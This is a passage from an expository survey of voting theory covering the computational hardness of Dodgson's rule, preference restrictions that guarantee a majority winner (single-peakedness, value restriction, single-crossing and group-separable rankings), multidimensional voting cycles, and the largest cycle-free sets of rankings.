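For Dodgson's rule, the difficulty lies in choosing which rankings to change. Moving an alternative up past one rival may help only because it can then pass the next, and the same few changes may have to overturn many defeats. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that finding the winner is NP-hard. *Exact Analysis of Dodgson Elections*, by Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, later showed that it is among the hardest problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could submit one batch of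 NP questions and immediately receive correct answers.

These results concern the worst cases as the number of alternatives grows. With three alternatives, as in the table above, there are only six rankings to compare. For larger elections, *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) lists practical methods for Dodgson's rule, including integer programming, which finds exact winners, and approximation algorithms for cases that do not need an exact answer.

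Inside the Condorcet-winner domain, the three rules elect the Condorcet winner, so all the hard cases for finding a winner lie outside it. Finding the whole Kemeny ranking can still be hard inside the domain, as an argument in the survey by Elkind and colleagues shows. If we add a new alternative that everyone ranks first to any profile, it becomes the Condorcet winner, but ranking the others is exactly as hard as before.

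On single-peaked profiles both tasks are easy, because the majorities never form a cycle. If the number of voters is odd, there are no ties, so the majority relation is a ranking. It is the only Kemeny ranking, because any other ranking reverses at least one majority preference. Its top alternative is the Condorcet winner, which Dodgson's and Young's rules also elect.

With an even number of voters, a single-peaked profile may have weak Condorcet winners but no strict one. Kemeny's rule and the weak version of Young's rule then elect all the weak Condorcet winners, but Dodgson's rule may not. Suppose two voters have the rankings abc and bca, which are single-peaked on the line a–b–c. Alternatives a and b are both weak Condorcet winners. With two voters, an alternative beats every rival only if both voters rank it first. This takes two adjacent swaps for a and one for b, so Dodgson's rule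 elects only b.

Elkind and colleagues describe a fast algorithm for this case. It relies on the facts that every Dodgson winner of a single-peaked profile is a weak Condorcet winner and that some optimal sequence of swaps changes the rankings of at most two voters. Computing the Dodgson score of an arbitrary alternative is less straightforward, because the swaps can produce rankings that are no longer single-peaked, but *Election Score Can Be Harder Than Winner* (2018) proves that a fast method exists for that too.

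## Preference restrictions that guarantee a majority winner

A group needs an extension of majority voting only if its members' rankings can lack a Condorcet winner. If the group knows enough about those rankings, it may be able to rule this out in advance. The best-known restriction that rules it out is single-peakedness, which Duncan Black described in 1948. Arrow discussed it in his 1951 book as a form of similarity among voters. Barberà and colleagues explain that voters with such preferences judge the alternatives along a common dimension even if they disagree about which is best.

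### Single-peaked rankings

A voter's ranking is single-peaked on a line if the voter prefers x to y whenever x lies between the voter's favourite and y. On the line a–b–c, the single-peaked rankings are abc, bac, bca and cba. A voter whose favourite is b may rank a and c in either order because they lie on opposite sides of b.

Elkind and colleagues give two equivalent tests for whether a voter's ranking is single-peaked on a line. The first is that the ranking has no valley, which is an alternative ranked below both something on its left and something on its right. The second is that the voter's top two alternatives are neighbours on the line, the top three form an unbroken stretch, and so on down the ranking.

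Preferences over quantities often pass these tests. A politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20% would not normally rank 70% second and 40% third. But some sensible preferences fail them. Parents who would pay for a private school unless the state schools were excellent may rank high spending on state schools first, low spending second and medium spending last.

### The median voter theorem

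Black's theorem is that if preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the median voter's favourite beats every other alternative in a pairwise majority vote. For any alternative on one side of the median favourite, the median voter and everyone whose favourite lies on the other side form a majority that prefers the median favourite.

With 2*k* voters, numbered from left to right by their favourites, the two middle voters are *k* and *k* + 1. Half the voters have favourites at or to the left of voter *k*'s, and the other half have favourites at or to the right of voter *k* + 1's. Each of these two favourites, and every alternative between them, gets at least half the votes against any rival, so they are all weak Condorcet winners. If the two middle voters have the same favourite, it beats every other alternative outright.

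For example, suppose six voters have the favourites a, a, b, d, d and e on the line a–b–c–d–e. The two middle voters' favourites are b and d, so b, c and d are all weak Condorcet winners, although c is nobody's favourite.

With an odd number of voters, the theorem yields a complete majority ranking as well as a winner. If we remove the winner, the voters' rankings of the remaining alternatives are still single-peaked on the shortened line, so one of those alternatives is a new Condorcet winner. Repeating this step ranks all the alternatives.

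When the number of voters is even, majority rule may not produce such an ordering. Suppose two voters rank the alternatives bac and two rank them cba. Then a ties with c, and c ties with b, yet everyone prefers b to a. The ties are not transitive, although the strict majority preferences contain no cycle.

### Value restriction

Single-peakedness requires all the alternatives to be ordered on one line, which is more than is needed to guarantee a majority winner. If there are no ties, any majority cycle implies a cycle among just three alternatives. For example, suppose a beats b, b beats c, c beats d, and d beats a. If c beats a, then a, b and c form a cycle, and if a beats c, then a, c and d do. The same step shortens any longer cycle. So to rule out cycles, it is enough to check each set of three alternatives, or triple.

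*A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions* (Sen, 1966) introduced value restriction, which generalizes several earlier conditions, including single-peakedness. A profile is value-restricted if every triple of alternatives contains one that no voter ranks first among the three, one that no voter ranks in the middle, or one that no voter ranks last. The alternative and the position may differ from triple to triple.

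Single-peaked profiles are value-restricted because, in any triple of alternatives on the line, no voter ranks the middle one last. With single-caved rankings, the opposite case, each voter has a least favourite point on the line and prefers alternatives further away from it, so no voter ranks the middle alternative of a triple first. People might rank sites for a polluting factory this way.

Elsholtz and List (2005), in *A simple proof of Sen's possibility theorem on majority decisions*, restate value restriction by dividing the six rankings of a triple into two groups of rotations: abc, bca and cab in one, and acb, cba and bac in the other. The triple is value-restricted exactly when at least one ranking from each group is missing. For example, if nobody holds abc or acb, then a never comes first. If nobody holds abc or cba, then b is never in the middle, and if nobody holds abc or bac,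 then c never comes last. The nine ways to take one ranking from each group match the nine combinations of an alternative with a position.

Value restriction prevents majority cycles because any two majorities have a voter in common. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. Some voter belongs to both the majority for a over b and the majority for b over c, and so ranks them abc. Likewise, some voter prefers b to c and c to a, and so ranks them bca, and some voter prefers c to a and a to b, and so ranks them cab. Across these three rankings, each alternative appears first, second, and last, so the triple is not value-restricted.

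The argument also works with ties. Suppose the number of voters is even, majorities prefer a to b and b to c, and the voters split evenly between a and c. The half who prefer c to a share a member with each majority, because a half and a majority add up to more than all the voters. So abc, bca and cab again all occur, which value restriction rules out. Strict majority preferences are therefore transitive in a value-restricted profile, and some alternative loses to no other, whether the number of voters is odd or even.

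Sen's own theorem also allows voters to be indifferent. An alternative that ties for first place in a triple then counts as both first and second. To obtain a transitive majority relation, Sen assumed that, for each triple, the number of voters who are not indifferent among all three alternatives is odd.

### The sense in which the condition is necessary

A profile can have a transitive majority relation without being value-restricted. If one voter ranks the alternatives abc, one ranks them bca and three rank them cab, the last three outvote the others on every pair, so the majority ranking is cab. But each alternative is ranked first by some voter, second by another and third by another, so the profile violates Sen's value restriction.

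In 1969, Sen and Prasanta Pattanaik, and also Ken-ichi Inada, called conditions of this kind necessary. They meant that whenever a set of rankings violates such a condition, some way of distributing voters over those rankings makes the majority relation intransitive. A particular profile may violate the condition and still have a transitive majority relation.

Elkind and colleagues prove a version for a fixed odd number of voters, at least three, who all draw their rankings from the same admissible set. If the set is not value-restricted, it contains the three rotations of some triple, say abc, bca and cab. If *s* + 1 of 2*s* + 3 voters rank abc, another *s* + 1 rank bca and the last ranks cab, then a beats b and c beats a by *s* + 2 votes to *s* + 1, and b beats c by 2*s* + 2 to 1. The five-voter case is the profile on which the Condorcet extensions disagreed. An admissible set is therefore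 cycle-free for such an electorate exactly when it is value-restricted, which for three alternatives allows at most four of the six rankings.

If voters may be indifferent, conditions other than value restriction can also guarantee a majority winner. Sen and Pattanaik used limited agreement, under which every triple contains two alternatives x and y such that everyone likes x at least as much as y. They also used extremal restriction, which requires that if some voter prefers a to b and b to c, then anyone who ranks c alone at the top must rank a alone at the bottom, and vice versa. When all rankings are strict, both conditions imply value restriction.

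Gaertner (2002), in *Domain restrictions*, distinguishes these qualitative conditions from requirements on how many voters hold each ranking. Elsholtz and List give an exact requirement of the second kind, a version of a result by Nicholas Miller. Two voters with opposite rankings, such as abc and cba, cancel out because they disagree on every pair. Cancelling as many voters as possible in this way leaves at most three different rankings of the triple. If the number of voters is odd, there is a cycle exactly when the remaining rankings are the three rotations of one ranking and each is held by fewer than half of the remaining voters. In the example above, the remaining rankings have 1, 1 and 3 voters, and 3 is more than half of 5, so there is no cycle.

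A condition that depends only on which rankings occur cannot be weaker than value restriction and still exclude all majority cycles. If it allowed abc, bca and cab to occur together, a cycle would arise when each of them had a thousand voters and every other ranking had one.

The price of ignoring the numbers is high in larger electorates, as the count for three alternatives shows.

| Voters | All profiles | Single-peaked on some line | Value-restricted | Condorcet winner exists |
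|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 216 | 168 (78%) | 204 (94%) | 204 (94%) |
| 5 | 7,776 | 2,976 (38%) | 5,316 (68%) | 7,236 (93%) |
| 7 | 279,936 | 48,768 (17%) | 110,004 (39%) | 258,936 (92%) |

With more voters, it becomes more likely that someone holds a ranking that breaks the restriction, but one such voter rarely creates a cycle.

### Single-crossing rankings

Single-peakedness orders the alternatives along a line, while single-crossing orders the voters. A profile is single-crossing if the voters can be ordered so that, for every pair of alternatives a and b, everyone who prefers a comes before everyone who prefers b, or the reverse. In models of income taxation, for example, economists order voters by income. If someone prefers the higher of two tax rates, so does everyone poorer, because they gain more from redistribution.

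Three voters with the rankings abc, cab and cba, in that order, form a single-crossing profile. The order of a and c and the order of b and c reverse after the first voter, and the order of a and b reverses after the second. The profile is not single-peaked on any line, because each alternative comes last once.

If the number of voters is odd, the middle voter's ranking is the majority ranking. Paul Rothstein published this result in 1991. All voters who disagree with the middle voter about a given pair are on the same side of that voter, so they are fewer than half. In the example, the middle voter has the ranking cab, and majorities prefer c to a, a to b and c to b. With an even number of voters, one alternative beats another exactly when both middle voters prefer it.

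Single-peaked profiles need not have such a representative voter. The rankings abcd, bcda and cbad are single-peaked on the line a–b–c–d, and their majority ranking is bcad, which no voter holds. The median voter's favourite comes first in the majority ranking, but a different voter can be the median once that alternative is removed.

A profile can also be single-peaked without being single-crossing. The rankings abcd, abdc, bacd and badc are all single-peaked on the line c–b–a–d. If the profile were single-crossing, the four voters could be ordered so that, for each pair of alternatives, all who prefer one come before all who prefer the other. The voters split two against two on a and b, and again on c and d, so the first two in the order would have to agree on both pairs. But no two of the voters agree on both.

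If a profile is single-crossing and every alternative is somebody's favourite, then it is single-peaked on the line given by the first voter's ranking. Suppose that the first voter ranks a above b above c, and that a later voter ranks both a and c above b. Some voter has b as their favourite. That voter and the first voter both prefer b to c, while the later voter prefers c to b. Since the preference between b and c changes only once in the order of voters, the voter who likes b best must come before the later voter. But the first and later voters both prefer a to b, so everyone between them must too, which is a contradiction.

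### Single-peaked rankings on a tree

In 1982 the economist Gabrielle Demange replaced the line with a tree, a network of alternatives in which exactly one path connects any two. A ranking is single-peaked on the tree if it is single-peaked along every path. A tree may fit politics better than a line when parties at one extreme, such as an environmental party and a women's rights party, have no natural order.

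The simplest tree that is not a line is a star, with z in the centre and a, b and c each connected only to z. The single-peaked rankings on it are those that put z first or second. Suppose three voters have the rankings azbc, bzca and czab. Alternative z is nobody's favourite, but it beats each of the others by two votes to one. The other three form a cycle, because a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a.

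Demange proved that with an odd number of voters, there is always a Condorcet winner when preferences are single-peaked on a tree. Start at any alternative and keep moving to a neighbour that beats the current one, until no neighbour does. The walk never goes back along a connection, since that would reverse a majority, and a tree has no loops, so the walk must stop at an alternative w that beats all its neighbours. Take any alternative y further away, and let x be the neighbour of w on the path to y. A majority prefers w to x. Nobody in that majority can prefer y to x, because they would then rank x below both w and y even though it lies between them, which single-peakedness rules out. So they all prefer x to y, and therefore w to y.

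The star example shows that the majority relation need not be transitive below the winner. Demange showed that lines are the only trees that guarantee transitivity. On any other tree, majority rule always gives a social choice correspondence but may not give a social welfare function. If z is removed from the menu, a majority winner is no longer guaranteed.

Single-peaked preferences on a circle, unlike those on a tree, do not guarantee a majority winner. A ranking is single-peaked on a circle if it is single-peaked on the line that results from cutting the circle at some point. For example, a voter choosing a day of the week for a regular meeting may like days less the further they are from a favourite in either direction. With three alternatives, every ranking qualifies, including abc, bca and cab, so the restriction cannot prevent a majority cycle.

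### Group-separable rankings

Inada introduced group-separable rankings in 1964. Under this restriction, every set of two or more alternatives can be split into two groups so that each voter ranks everything in one group above everything in the other. Voters may differ about which group they rank higher.

Suppose three people are choosing a city to visit, and each compares continents before cities.

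| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Lisbon | Madrid | Austin | Calgary |
| Ben | Madrid | Lisbon | Calgary | Austin |
| Cat | Austin | Calgary | Madrid | Lisbon |

Europe beats North America by two votes to one. Within Europe, Ben and Cat prefer Madrid to Lisbon, so Madrid is the Condorcet winner. Cat has the deciding vote between the two European cities despite preferring North America. The same method finds a winner in any such profile with an odd number of voters. The majority chooses a group, then a smaller group inside it, and so on until one alternative remains.

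Group-separable rankings are value-restricted because any triple can be divided into a pair and a single alternative that no voter ranks between them. Value-restricted rankings need not be group-separable. The rankings abcd and cadb are value-restricted, as are any two rankings, but the four alternatives cannot be divided into two groups so that each voter ranks all of one group above all of the other.

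### Which restriction contains which

Single-peaked, single-crossing and group-separable profiles are all value-restricted. Single-crossing profiles are value-restricted because they cannot contain three voters who rank some three alternatives abc, bca and cab. Only the first of these voters prefers a to c, only the second prefers b to a, and only the third prefers c to b. Whichever voter came between the other two in the single-crossing order would therefore disagree with both of them about some pair, which single-crossing rules out.

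None of the three restrictions (single-peakedness, single-crossing and group-separability) implies another. The four rankings of a, b and c that put c first or last are group-separable, but they are not single-peaked because each alternative comes last in at least one of them. The rankings abc, bac and bca are both single-peaked and single-crossing, but they are not group-separable because each alternative is in the middle once. The profile abcd, abdc, bacd, badc is both single-peaked and group-separable but not single-crossing.

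Single-peakedness on a tree is more general than single-peakedness on a line, but it neither implies value restriction nor is implied by it. The star example with azbc, bzca and czab is not value-restricted. Conversely, the profile abc, cab, cba is value-restricted but not single-peaked on any tree, because every tree with three alternatives is a line.

The narrowest of these restrictions places both voters and alternatives at points on a line and has each voter prefer whichever alternative is closer. Such profiles are called 1-Euclidean. They are single-peaked, and they are also single-crossing because voters' preference between any two alternatives switches at the midpoint between them. Elkind and colleagues give an example with three voters and six alternatives that is single-peaked and single-crossing but not 1-Euclidean.

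The table shows what each restriction guarantees when the number of voters is odd.

| Restriction | Condorcet winner | Transitive majority relation | Some voter holds the majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked on a line | yes | yes | not always |
| Single-crossing | yes | yes | yes |
| Group-separable | yes | yes | not always |
| Value-restricted | yes | yes | not always |
| Single-peaked on a tree | yes | not always | not always |
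| Single-peaked on a circle | not always | not always | not always |

### Testing whether a profile is single-peaked

If the line is unknown, trying every ordering of the alternatives is slow. *A Characterization of Single-Peaked Preferences* (Ballester and Haeringer, 2011) shows that a profile is single-peaked on some line exactly when it contains neither of two patterns, so it is enough to check for those.

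One is the familiar pattern of three voters who each rank a different one of three alternatives last.

The other pattern consists of two voters and four alternatives. One voter ranks a and d above b, and b above c. The other ranks c and d above b, and b above a. The rankings dabc and dcba are an example. Since a and c each come last for someone, they must be the ends of the line, with b and d between them. The first voter's top two are a and d, so d must be next to a. The second voter's top two are c and d, so d must also be next to c. This is impossible because b also has to lie between a and c. In this example d is still the majority winner, since both voters rank it first. The rankings also satisfy the single-peaked condition on each triple separately, but no single line works for all the triples.

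The usual algorithm builds the line from the ends inwards, because an alternative that some voter ranks last must be at an end. Elkind and colleagues illustrate it with the rankings edbca, edcba and decab.

1. The alternatives in last place are a and b, so they become the ends of the line.
2. Among the remaining alternatives c, d and e, all three voters rank c last, so c goes next to a or next to b. The first voter prefers b to c and also prefers e to c. If c were next to b, it would lie between e and b and form a valley. So c goes next to a.
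3. Nothing determines the order of d and e, so the profile is single-peaked on both a–c–d–e–b and a–c–e–d–b.

The algorithm reports failure if three different alternatives are ranked last at the same stage, or if the voters' rankings require the same alternative to be placed on both sides. For example, with the rankings dabc and dcba, a and c go at the ends and b is placed next. The first ranking requires b to be next to c, but the second requires it to be next to a. Elkind and colleagues prove Ballester and Haeringer's theorem by showing that whenever the algorithm fails, the rankings responsible contain one of the two patterns.

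Value restriction has only one forbidden pattern, the three-voter majority cycle, while single-crossing has 30. No finite list of forbidden patterns describes the 1-Euclidean profiles. No list, even an infinite one, describes single-peakedness on a tree, because removing an alternative can destroy the property.

### Cycles in two dimensions

A budget usually covers more than one kind of spending, so a single line may not describe the choice. One way to generalize single-peakedness is to use two lines and count an alternative as between two others only if it is between them on both lines. This restriction excludes very little. Elkind and colleagues prove that every profile with up to four alternatives is single-peaked in this sense for some pair of lines, and that with three lines the same is true for up to 16 alternatives.

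A spatial model represents each proposal and each voter's ideal as a point, and voters prefer whichever proposal is closer to their ideal. If all the points lie on a line, there is always a Condorcet winner when the number of voters is odd. If the points are spread over a plane, majority preferences can form a cycle.

Suppose the coordinates are the changes in spending on schools and roads, in millions, with negative numbers for cuts. Ann's ideal is (0, 0), Ben's is (6, 0) and Cat's is (0, 6). The proposals are a = (0, 2), b = (4, 0) and c = (2, 4), and the table gives each proposal's distance from each ideal point.

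| Voter | Distance to a | Distance to b | Distance to c | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | abc |
| Ben | 6.3 | 2.0 | 5.7 | bca |
| Cat | 4.0 | 7.2 | 2.8 | cab |

When voters prefer proposals closer to their ideal points and every point in the plane can be proposed, an undefeated proposal almost never exists if the number of voters is odd and at least three. A proposal x loses if more than half the ideal points lie strictly on one side of some straight line through x, because a small step towards that side, at right angles to the line, brings the proposal closer to all of them. If x is nobody's ideal point, some line through x misses every ideal point. Since the number of voters is odd, one side of that line has a majority, so x loses.

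An undefeated point must therefore be some voter's ideal point. If an undefeated point x is the ideal point of exactly one voter, the other voters' ideal points must be split evenly between the two sides of every line through x that misses them. As the line rotates about x, one of these points can change sides only if another crosses the opposite way at the same moment. The other voters must therefore form pairs whose ideal points lie in opposite directions from x. With three voters, all three ideal points must lie on one line.

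Charles Plott found this kind of condition in 1967 for a broader class of preferences. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, extended it to a continuous distribution of voters. In that setting, a point is undefeated only if, for every cone of directions, as many voters want to move into the cone as want to move the opposite way.

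A small shift in one voter's ideal point can violate the condition and leave no Condorcet winner. If five voters have the ideal points (0, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), then (0, 0) is the Condorcet winner. If the second voter's ideal point moves to (1, 0.1), there is no winner. Three of the five voters now prefer (−0.0025, 0.05) to (0, 0). Each of the other four ideal points also loses, because the other voters' ideal points all lie on one side of it and those voters prefer a point slightly closer to them.

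### From any proposal to any other

When no point is undefeated, a series of majority votes can lead to almost any proposal. Ann, Ben and Cat can start at (1, 1) and, in three votes, reach a proposal that all three like less.

| Proposal | Who votes for the change | Ann's distance | Ben's distance | Cat's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | starting point | 1.41 | 5.10 | 5.10 |
| (1, −0.9) | Ann and Ben | 1.35 | 5.08 | 6.97 |
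| (−0.9, −0.9) | Ann and Cat | 1.27 | 6.96 | 6.96 |
| (6.8, 6.8) | Ben and Cat | 9.62 | 6.85 | 6.85 |

Each new proposal is almost the mirror image of the previous one across the line through two voters' ideal points. The exact mirror image would be as far from each of these voters as the previous proposal was, so stopping slightly short of it brings the new proposal a little closer to both. The new proposal wins with their two votes, although it is much worse for the third voter.

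Ignoring the small shortfalls, three such votes take a proposal (*p*, *q*) to (6 + *q*, 6 + *p*), so every six votes add 12 to both coordinates. Repeating them moves the proposal as far away as we like. Once it is far enough away, any given target is closer to all three voters than the current proposal is, and wins unanimously. So some series of majority votes leads from any proposal to any other.

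In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved this for any number of voters with distance-based preferences and no undefeated point. His *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) extended the result to voters with any continuous utility functions, provided no two voters' preferences coincide locally. A sequence of majority votes can then generally lead from almost any point to almost any other, so whoever controls the order of votes can reach nearly any outcome, even one that every voter likes less than some other outcome.

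The theorem concerns the outcomes a series of votes could reach. In the example, the agenda setter must know all the ideal points, and the voters must always choose the closer proposal without looking ahead. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, report that some political scientists thought such results made a science of politics impossible, while others were much less worried.

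In practice, majorities often settle on stable policies, and in 1981 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why. *Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences* (Crès and Tvede, 2025) reviews several possible answers, including a higher quota. Joseph Greenberg showed in 1979 that with *d* dimensions, some proposal is always undefeated if a change needs more than *d*/(*d* + 1) of the votes. In two dimensions this is more than two thirds, so Ann, Ben and Cat would have to agree unanimously to change a proposal. In ten dimensions, it is more than 90%. Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff found that a quota of 64% is enough in any number of dimensions if voters' characteristics follow a suitably concave distribution.

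Crès and Tvede keep simple majority but make voters more reluctant to change. They assume that the changes a voter supports all lie within a cone around a single direction. If the angle between this direction and the edge of the cone is less than 45 degrees for every voter, some proposal is undefeated, however many dimensions there are. In two dimensions, an angle of less than 60 degrees is enough.

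Their proof again uses the fact that any two majorities share a voter. If two changes have majority support, some voter supports both, so their directions cannot be too far apart. All the changes that could defeat a given proposal therefore lie on one side of it, and a fixed-point theorem shows that some proposal has no such changes.

Voters could be reluctant in this way because they are uncertain about their own ideal points. Suppose each voter knows only that their ideal point lies within a certain distance of a best guess, and supports a change only if it is better for every ideal point in that range. In two dimensions, simple majority then has an undefeated proposal if this distance is always more than half the distance from the best guess to the current policy.

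## How large cycle-free sets are and which rule works on most of them

A group that restricts its members' rankings to avoid majority cycles will usually want the loosest restriction that works, because someone might hold the rankings it excludes. So it matters how many rankings the group can admit at once, and whether a different voting rule would let it admit more.

### Never conditions

A cycle-free set, usually called a Condorcet domain, is a set of rankings from which an odd number of voters can never produce a majority cycle. By Sen's theorem, a set is cycle-free exactly when it is value-restricted. *An orderly algorithm for generation of Condorcet Domains* (Zhou and Markström, 2025) expresses value restriction as a list of never conditions, one for each triple, such as "a never comes last among a, b and c".

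The size of the whole set depends on how the conditions on different triples interact. With four alternatives, suppose that c is never ranked between a and b, a never between b and d, d never between a and c, and b never between c and d. Only four of the 24 rankings satisfy all four conditions: abcd, bdac, cadb and dcba. Adding any other ranking makes a majority cycle possible, so this small set is maximal.

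### Johnson's conjecture and Fishburn's sets

Single-peakedness on a fixed line allows many more rankings, 2ᵐ⁻¹ for *m* alternatives. Other cycle-free sets that theorists found in the 1970s had the same size, and in 1978 R. C. Johnson conjectured that no cycle-free set could be larger.

Johnson and J. M. Abello refuted the conjecture six years later. Accounts differ on how much larger their sets were than the conjectured maximum. Akello-Egwell, Leedham-Green and colleagues (2023), in *Condorcet Domains of Degree at most Seven*, credit them with sets of at least 3·2ᵐ⁻² − 4 rankings, which is 44 instead of 32 for six alternatives. Karpov, Markström and colleagues (2026), in *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains*, describe the gain as only an additive constant. John Craven, unaware of this work, made the same conjecture in 1992. The mathematician Peter Fishburn found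 a counterexample for five alternatives, then generalized it into the alternating scheme, a method for any number of alternatives.

The scheme numbers the alternatives 1, 2, 3 and so on along a line. In each triple, the middle alternative must never be ranked first of the three if its number is even, and never last if its number is odd.

With four alternatives on the line a–b–c–d, b has number 2 and c has number 3. So b never comes first among a, b and c or among a, b and d, and c never comes last among a, c and d or among b, c and d. We can find the rankings by looking at the place of c:

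- If c is first, its own conditions hold automatically, and b may not be the best of the other three. This gives cabd, cadb, cdab and cdba.
- If c is second, the alternative above it cannot be b, since b would then be the best of a, b and c. This gives acbd, acdb, dcab and dcba.
- If c is third, d must be below it, because c may not be below both d and another alternative. That leaves a and b on top, with a above b, so the ranking is abcd.
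- If c is last, it violates its conditions.

The set has nine rankings, one more than the eight single-peaked ones, so Johnson's conjecture already fails for four alternatives.

### The largest sets

The maximum size of a cycle-free set is hard to compute and is known only for up to eight alternatives. Akello-Egwell and colleagues listed every maximal cycle-free set for up to seven alternatives. If sets that differ only in how the alternatives are named count as one, there are 31 for four alternatives, 256,895 for six and 171,870,480 for seven. For four to seven alternatives, Fishburn's sets are the only ones of maximum size.

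| Alternatives | All rankings | Single-peaked | Fishburn's set | Largest cycle-free set | Largest as share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 67% |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 38% |
| 5 | 120 | 16 | 20 | 20 | 17% |
| 6 | 720 | 32 | 45 | 45 | 6.3% |
| 7 | 5,040 | 64 | 100 | 100 | 2.0% |
| 8 | 40,320 | 128 | 222 | 224 | 0.56% |

For eight alternatives, the largest cycle-free set has two more rankings than Fishburn's. Leedham-Green, Markström and Riis (2023) proved this with a supercomputer search in *The Largest Condorcet Domain on 8 Alternatives*. Renaming the alternatives does not change a set's size, so the search only had to cover sets that contain the ranking 12345678. This reduces the possible never conditions for each of the 56 triples from nine to six, which still leaves 6⁵⁶, or about 4 × 10⁴³, combinations.

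Their program starts with all 40,320 rankings, imposes a condition on one triple of alternatives at a time and removes the rankings that violate it. If the earlier conditions imply one for the next triple, the program tries only that one. It abandons a branch when every set it could lead to would be a duplicate or would not be maximal. The search found a single set of 224 rankings, apart from renamings and reversals, and no larger one. Fishburn's set is still the largest that contains both a ranking and its reverse.

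For up to eight alternatives, the maximum size of a cycle-free set is 4 × 5^((*m*−3)/2), rounded up. If that pattern continued, each extra alternative would multiply the maximum by about √5, or 2.236, on average. Akello-Egwell and colleagues left open whether it does. The formula gives 500 for nine alternatives, and the largest known set has 492.

Karpov and colleagues found that record set, and records for every number of alternatives up to 25. They had noticed that the largest sets contain slightly smaller record sets. For example, deleting one suitable alternative from the largest set for seven alternatives gives a largest set for six. Deleting another suitable alternative instead gives the same set with the alternatives renamed. Their program therefore takes two copies of a large set and overlaps them so that each copy has one alternative that the other lacks. The copies fix the never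 conditions on every triple except those that contain both of these alternatives, so for 20 alternatives the program has to choose conditions for only 18 of the 1,140 triples. Even so, the largest runs took days on several thousand processor cores. The record for 20 alternatives is 3,155,366 rankings, six times the number of single-peaked ones.

Another of Fishburn's methods turns a record for 20 alternatives into a lower bound for every larger number. It replaces one alternative in every ranking of a cycle-free set with a whole ranking from a second cycle-free set, in all combinations. The new set is also cycle-free, because three alternatives from the inserted block satisfy a never condition from the second set, and if only two come from the block, the third is never ranked between them. All other triples behave as in the first set. The size of the new set is the product of the two sizes,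 and its number of alternatives is one less than the sum of the two numbers of alternatives. Every 19 additional alternatives can therefore multiply the size by 3,155,366, a factor of 2.198 per alternative, so the largest cycle-free sets grow at least about as fast as 2.198ᵐ.

Ran Raz proved in 2000 that a cycle-free set on *m* alternatives contains at most *c*ᵐ orderings, for some constant *c*. His proof covers a wider class of sets, and Akello-Egwell and colleagues point out that it cannot yield a realistic value of *c*. A conjecture of Fishburn's would imply a growth rate of at most 3.

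Raz's bound implies that the share of all rankings a cycle-free set can contain tends to zero as the number of alternatives *m* grows, because *m*! eventually outgrows *c*ᵐ for any constant *c*. The largest known set for 20 alternatives contains about one ranking in 770 billion. A group with many options can therefore rule out cycles in advance only if its members' rankings all come from a tiny share of the possible ones.

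### Size and variety

A large set of rankings may still leave voters little choice. In one labelling of the 224-ranking set, every voter's favourite is one of alternatives 1 to 4 and every voter's last choice is one of 5 to 8. In the smaller set of 128 single-peaked rankings, any alternative can be a voter's favourite.

*Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* (Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how well a set covers the space of all rankings. A ranking's distance from the set is the number of swaps of neighbouring alternatives needed to reach the closest ranking in the set. Outer diversity is 1 − 2d/p, where d is the average distance over all rankings and p is the number of pairs of alternatives. A set with a single ranking scores 0, because a random ranking disagrees with it on half the pairs on average. The set of all rankings scores 1.

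With four alternatives, a smaller cycle-free set can be more diverse than a larger one. The diversity score is 1 − 2d/6, where d is the average number of swaps from a ranking to the nearest one in the set and 6 is the number of pairs. For Fishburn's nine rankings, d is exactly 1 and the score is 0.67. Another set contains the eight rankings in which a is first or last, b is first or last among the rest, and c and d come in either order. Moving a to the nearer end takes half a swap on average, and doing the same for b among the other three takes a third. The average distance is therefore 5/6 of a swap, and the score is 0.72.

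Sets built in this way, with each alternative in turn at one end of those that remain, belong to the group-separable family. Faliszewski and colleagues found that the one for six alternatives has an outer diversity of 0.649, the highest of all 256,895 maximal cycle-free sets. The average is 0.495, and Fishburn's set of 45 rankings scores 0.538. Across these sets, outer diversity correlates more strongly with the number of triples that have an alternative never in the middle (0.714) than with size (0.345). For eight alternatives, some group-separable sets of 128 rankings are notably more diverse than the record set of 224.

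As the number of alternatives grows, the outer diversity of this group-separable set falls to 1/2, which means that a random ranking disagrees with the closest ranking in the set on a quarter of all pairs. For single-crossing sets, it falls to 0. Whether any cycle-free set can stay above 1/2 is an open question.

A group that needs only a winner, not a majority ordering, can allow much more varied preferences. On a star-shaped tree, where each voter must rank the central alternative first or second, outer diversity is 1 − 2/*m* + 4/*m*², which approaches 1 as *m* grows. But the vote decides little, because the central alternative wins unless a majority ranks the same other alternative first.

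### Five axioms and a continuum of voters

Majority rule works on all of these sets, but another rule might work on larger or more varied ones. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin compared majority rule with every other voting rule in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* (2008). They treat a voting rule as a method that takes a profile and a menu and returns the winners from that menu, possibly none. They ask for five properties. The four familiar ones are the Pareto property, anonymity, neutrality and independence in Nash's sense, under which a winner still wins when other alternatives are removed from the menu. The fifth, generic decisiveness, requires exactly one winner except at profiles with certain exact splits of the vote.

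Earlier theorists often avoided ties by assuming an odd number of voters, but Dasgupta and Maskin note that this presumably holds only half the time. They instead assume a continuum of voters, one for each point between 0 and 1, so that only the share of voters on each side matters. To allow for ties, they call a rule generically decisive if there is a finite list of exceptional ratios and the rule returns exactly one winner whenever no pair of alternatives splits the voters in one of those ratios. For majority rule on a cycle-free set, the only exceptional ratio is 1, an even split.

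A rule works well on a set of rankings if it has all five properties whenever every voter's ranking is in that set. With three or more alternatives, no rule works well on the set of all rankings. Dasgupta and Maskin derive this from Arrow's theorem.

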